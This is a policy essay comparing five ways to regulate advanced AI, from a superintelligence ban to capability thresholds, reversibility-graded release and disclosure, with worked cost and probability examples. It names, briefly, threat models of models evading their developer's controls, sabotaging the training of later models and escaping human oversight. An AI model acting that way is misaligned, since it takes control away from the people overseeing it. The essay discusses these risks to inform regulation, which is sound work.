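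The case for prohibiting superintelligence is that losing control of a system more capable than people could be irreversible, and they might never get a second attempt. The prohibition would leave existing products alone, and its supporters want companies to keep building controllable tools for health, energy and education. Society would give up only the extra benefits of superintelligence, which are hypothetical but could be enormous.

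GM food shows how the two conditions, scientific consensus and strong public support, could work in practice. Scientific reviewers have repeatedly found the approved foods as safe as conventional ones, but many Europeans still don't want them. If the EU had required both, those foods would probably still be illegal there. Nobody has the job of declaring a consensus, so a small group of dissenting scientists could dispute one for decades.

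Polls can measure public support, but campaigners can overstate the results. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Americans, 64 percent wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone who rejects unregulated development may want only modest rules.

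The trigger is vague too. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI vastly more capable than humans. Officials would need a warning sign they could recognise before superintelligence arrives. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a candidate, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Even this needed a correction within six weeks, when Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

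Lawmakers could improve the prohibition by adopting such a trigger, appointing a panel to judge the evidence, and publishing in advance which experiments would count. The panel would have to report by fixed dates, but the prohibition would stay in force if a report was late. Researchers would still be barred from building the prohibited system, so they would have to infer its safety from weaker systems that may behave differently. The prohibition would also have to be enforced in every country with enough chips to build such a system.

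### Government approval of each model

The best feature of approval is that one decision binds every company, so a developer waiting for permission doesn't lose ground to domestic rivals, who must wait too. Developers would also run the tests the agency wants, a feature of medicines regulation that Carpenter and Ezell admire.

Most of the recent American proposals would let the government block a model rather than require a licence. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would combine this power with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

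In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

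This draft sets a low threshold for harm but a very high one for evidence. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance that a model will help someone kill a million people within the next few years. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths, but the government could not block the model unless a 5 percent chance spread over several years counts as imminent. The standard that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November, "an unacceptable risk to the public", would easily cover this case, so he was asking for a much broader power than the one in his company's draft. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further "in most areas".

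The draft's evaluators might not be strict enough. They would register with the Commerce Department, but the AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would have done little in Gujarat, where auditors presumably knew they could lose a client by writing a strict report, even if they were paid for that report.

Congress could avoid the EU's deadlock by deciding once how much risk is acceptable and leaving officials to judge whether each model exceeds that limit. In the EU, governments vote on acceptability again for every crop. Congress could also set a deadline for the agency's decision, because a model can go ahead without a decision if the agency only has the power to block it, but not if the model needs a licence. If the agency missed the deadline, a model that no evaluator had flagged could go ahead, while a flagged one would stay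 in limited use.

However, nobody can yet measure the risk of a new kind of model precisely enough to compare it with a legal limit. An American agency also could not recall weights that a foreign company had published. The political prospects are poor too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

### Safeguards set off by capability thresholds

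Anthropic published its first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. If a model reaches a stated ability, the company must introduce stated safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has four main thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential
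- helping stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, to make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 (Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026)
- having the access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models
- automating or greatly accelerating research in fields such as AI itself

The safeguards for the lowest biological threshold include classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), checks on customers who want exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find a way around the protections.

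Of the five approaches, capability thresholds most resemble the precautions that worked, which were those against long nanotubes and the soybean with the Brazil nut gene. A threshold likewise ties a particular danger to a narrow remedy, and developers take on most of the burden only once the danger seems real. Anthropic was also unsure whether Claude Opus 4 needed the company's biological safeguards, and applied them as a precaution.

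### The pause commitment that Anthropic removed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the strongest remedy in its framework. The company had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

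Anthropic (2026) says it made the change because its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, Washington had become hostile to regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. RAND, for instance, had called the highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

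The point about competitors is a good one, because a company that stops alone removes only a small part of the total risk. But the promise was most valuable in exactly the situation where keeping it would be expensive. Anthropic replaced it with conditional promises for models that could greatly accelerate research:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
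- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay if it has to.

A rival can end the delay in the first case by catching up, whether or not Anthropic's model has become any safer. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in. In April it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It used that freedom in November, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so again.

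### Who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold

As in nanotoxicology, the biology tests don't settle how large the risk is. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get a clearer answer, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. At the lowest threshold, the company can apply the safeguards and carry on. At higher thresholds, caution might mean stopping, and the developer would then be more likely to get the benefit of the doubt, as happened with unregistered nanomaterials.

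Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if its argument depends heavily on competitors being no safer. The policy requires outside review only for models that could greatly accelerate research, and only if the public version of the report omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They have 30 days to comment, starting around the time the board receives the report, so their criticism could arrive after the decision. In April the trust gained the power to request a review and to approve or reject the reviewers.

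Anthropic's record so far is mixed. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders would have struggled to find out otherwise.

Putting the thresholds into law would fix the worst of this, because competitors would face the same duties. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate. The law should also cover tests that contradict each other. For example, it could treat a model as over the threshold until a better test settles it, and give the regulator a deadline for arranging one. Legislation would not solve the problem of safeguards that nobody can provide. If a law demanded the highest level of security today, it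 would amount to a ban, or regulators would ignore it.

### Caution graded by reversibility

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its advisory group on ethics published a joint statement on AI. According to the abstract in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they would let lower-risk applications progress faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". They also oppose weakening existing EU law and want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them.

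This approach fits the economics of waiting best, because caution is most valuable before an irreversible step. EU law largely ignored reversibility for GM crops. It required the same authorisation for planting an annual crop with no wild relatives in Europe as for planting one whose genes could spread.

Withdrawing a model may not undo the effects of its release. A user who got instructions for making a pathogen from the model will still have them after the company switches it off. Similarly, farmers can stop using glyphosate next season, but the resistant weeds will remain. Gradual adoption can also make a model harder to withdraw. If a thousand hospitals adopt a model one at a time, each can reverse its own decision, but a regulator who withdrew the model from all of them at once would cause a crisis.

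Human oversight can be equally ineffective. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a hypothetical housing clerk who must check a computer's ranking of 200 applicants in 40 minutes, or 12 seconds per applicant. The clerk can change any placement but cannot see how the computer produced it. An engineer who has to approve the actions of hundreds of AI agents would be in a similar position.

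The abstract does not specify who sorts deployments into these groups, so officials could have as much discretion as under the Commission's 2000 precautionary guidelines. The advisers also recommend more "technological sovereignty" for Europe, which may be sensible, but a foreign government could use it to argue that a safety rule is really meant to protect European companies.

Lawmakers could make the idea more definite by dividing a release into steps:

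1. The company's staff use the model in a sealed environment.
2. A few vetted customers use it.
3. Anyone can use it on the company's own servers.
4. The company publishes the weights.

Developers would need evidence from each stage of release before moving to the next, and the strongest evidence before publishing the weights. As in the Farm Scale Evaluations, a small release would provide evidence about the effects of a larger one. This would not protect against theft, because someone who stole a model at the first stage could publish its weights within a day.

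### Disclosure and audit without a power to stop

California and New York already rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

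A list of four developers is easy to enforce but would miss a fifth that caught up. Three years is also a long time to suspend state laws, because if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 23-fold before the states can act again.

Disclosure does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and every stricter rule depends on the information it produces. Anthropic, which supports transparency laws, uses a similar method for its own safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared." Because the company announces these goals and grades its progress in public, missing one would be embarrassing.

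The risk of embarrassment did not persuade nanomaterial makers to take part in voluntary reporting schemes, which they mostly ignored. A compulsory scheme would do better only if it also required companies to run new tests, which the 2017 American rule did not. Information also doesn't prevent harm if nobody acts on it, as happened with herbicide-resistant weeds.

Lawsuits could supply some of the missing pressure on companies. Mowshowitz quotes and supports Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. A published report that the company ignored would be useful evidence in such a case. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the company might not own enough to pay the damages.

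An emergency shutdown power would be a modest addition. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would work for a hosted model if somebody noticed the emergency in time, which is far from certain, given that Anthropic took ten weeks to notice its model's false murder tip.

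### One model, ninety days

A hypothetical company has just trained a model and wants to offer it on its own servers. Two tests measure whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It outscores expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, which puts it over the company's threshold. But in a laboratory trial, novices who use it do no better than novices with only the internet, a result below the threshold.

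Suppose the company began with a 20 percent estimate that the model was dangerous. The written test flags 95 percent of dangerous models, but also half of the harmless ones. The trial finds no effect for 95 percent of harmless models, but also for 40 percent of dangerous ones. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, the odds change from 1 in 4 to

1/4 × (0.95 / 0.50) × (0.40 / 0.95) = 1/5,

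which is a probability of about 17 percent. Two expensive tests have left the company almost where it started.

A larger trial could settle the matter, but it would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the novices' success rate from 5 to 10 percent. In total, that is over five times the 153 people in the published trial, so the larger one would probably take more than 90 days.

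| Rule | First two weeks | Day 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Nothing happens, because the model does not outperform all humans at most tasks | On sale, with whatever safeguards the company chose |
| Approval, as a licence | The agency asks for the larger trial | Off the market while the trial continues |
| Approval, as the power in Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators have to decide whether the risk is imminent | Probably on sale |
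| Capability thresholds | The company cannot rule out the danger and switches on its safeguards | On sale with safeguards |
| Graded by reversibility | Most users get a version that refuses risky biology, and vetted laboratories get full access | A review of attempted misuse decides whether to widen access, and the weights stay private |
| Disclosure and audit | The company publishes both results and releases the model | On sale, possibly before the first audit |

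The prohibition does not affect this model, although it is the strictest rule as written. The two forms of approval lead to opposite results because they treat the same uncertainty differently. Under a company framework, the outcome depends on who interprets the test results, so another developer could decide that the novice trial matters more and release the model without safeguards.

At 17 percent, classifiers that inconvenience a few biologists are clearly worthwhile. Keeping the whole model off the market is harder to justify if the company can restrict just the model's biology functions, unless testers find that users can easily bypass the restriction. So grading by reversibility gives the best result here. But someone with authority would have to require it, since a company that expects a rival to launch next week has a strong reason to give everyone full access.

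### When the missed harm is extinction

A supporter of the prohibition could reply that most of these objections concern cost and delay, which hardly matter next to extinction. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of extinction from AI claim only that nobody can dismiss the possibility, not that it is likely. On this view, a rule can be right even if the warning behind it will probably prove false.

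If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. A prohibition that gives up $50 trillion in benefits would then be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If the chance of extinction without any rule is 5 percent, the prohibition could still be the right choice even though it would be a false alarm 95 times in 100.

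But the prohibition also has to be better than cheaper rules. Suppose combining thresholds with approval costs $2 trillion and lowers the chance of extinction from 5 to 3.5 percent. The prohibition removes the whole risk if every country obeys it, but if even one country breaks it, the chance of extinction stays at 5 percent.

| Chance that the prohibition holds | Expected reduction in risk | Extra reduction over the cheaper rules | Value of the extra reduction | Extra cost |
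| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 1.0 point | $80 trillion | $48 trillion |
| 40% | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | $40 trillion | $48 trillion |

The prohibition is the better choice if it has a 50 percent chance of holding, but not if the chance is only 40 percent. Someone who also counts all future generations would put the loss from extinction so high that the cost of the rules no longer matters. In this example, that person should prefer the prohibition if its chance of holding is above 30 percent, because below that the cheaper rules are more likely to prevent extinction.

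These numbers are invented to illustrate the reply, which answers the complaint that a ban is expensive but doesn't show that a ban would work. A ban that only careful companies obeyed could even increase the risk by leaving AI development to less careful ones. Supporters would therefore help their case most by working out how countries could check each other's compliance, for instance by monitoring large data centres.

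### How the rules compare

Disclosure is the easiest of the five to justify, since it would be worth having even if advanced AI turned out to be harmless, but it is too weak alone. Capability thresholds have the best trigger, and reversibility seems the best guide to how strong the remedy should be. The two work well together because a threshold identifies the models that need extra caution, and the reversibility of the next step determines how much.

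Government approval makes the most sense for a few steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a model that has crossed a threshold. An agency that decides only those cases is less likely to stall than one that has to approve every model, and small developers of harmless models would have no approval costs.

The prohibition does worst on most of the seven questions. But the questions mostly test how well a rule would operate, and none of the other rules is designed to stop a system that nobody could control. If the prohibition had a clear trigger, a panel and an international agreement, it would become an approval rule with a very high standard of proof, which is close to how Russell describes it.

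| | Prohibition | Approval | Capability thresholds | Graded by reversibility | Disclosure and audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the trigger track danger? | Only for systems well beyond today's | Yes, if officials can assess each model | Best of the five, if the tests work | Partly, but a reversible release can do lasting harm | Roughly, which matters less because the duties are light |
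| Can developers produce the proof? | Not yet | For some known dangers | Easier to show that an ability exists than that it doesn't | Gradually, from each step of a release | Yes |
| Must someone decide by a date? | No | Only if the law sets a deadline and a default | No, unless a law adds one | Not specified | Deadlines for reports, but no decision |
| Does waiting produce knowledge? | Only with a research programme | If the agency demands useful tests | Somewhat, though models can outpace the tests | Yes, through limited use | Nobody waits, but reports add knowledge |
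| Who bears the cost? | Everyone who would have benefited | Developers, especially small ones, and users who wait | Mostly leading developers | People who want autonomous systems or published weights | Developers, lightly, and the victims of any harm it fails to stop |
| Who checks the checker? | Nobody yet | Courts and legislators | Mostly the company itself | Independent evaluators, if Europe builds the capacity | Auditors, whom the company may choose |
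| What happens at the border? | Fails unless every capable country joins | Can stop a service but not a file | Developers without thresholds gain an advantage | Limits published weights only where it applies | Little conflict, and other countries can use the reports |
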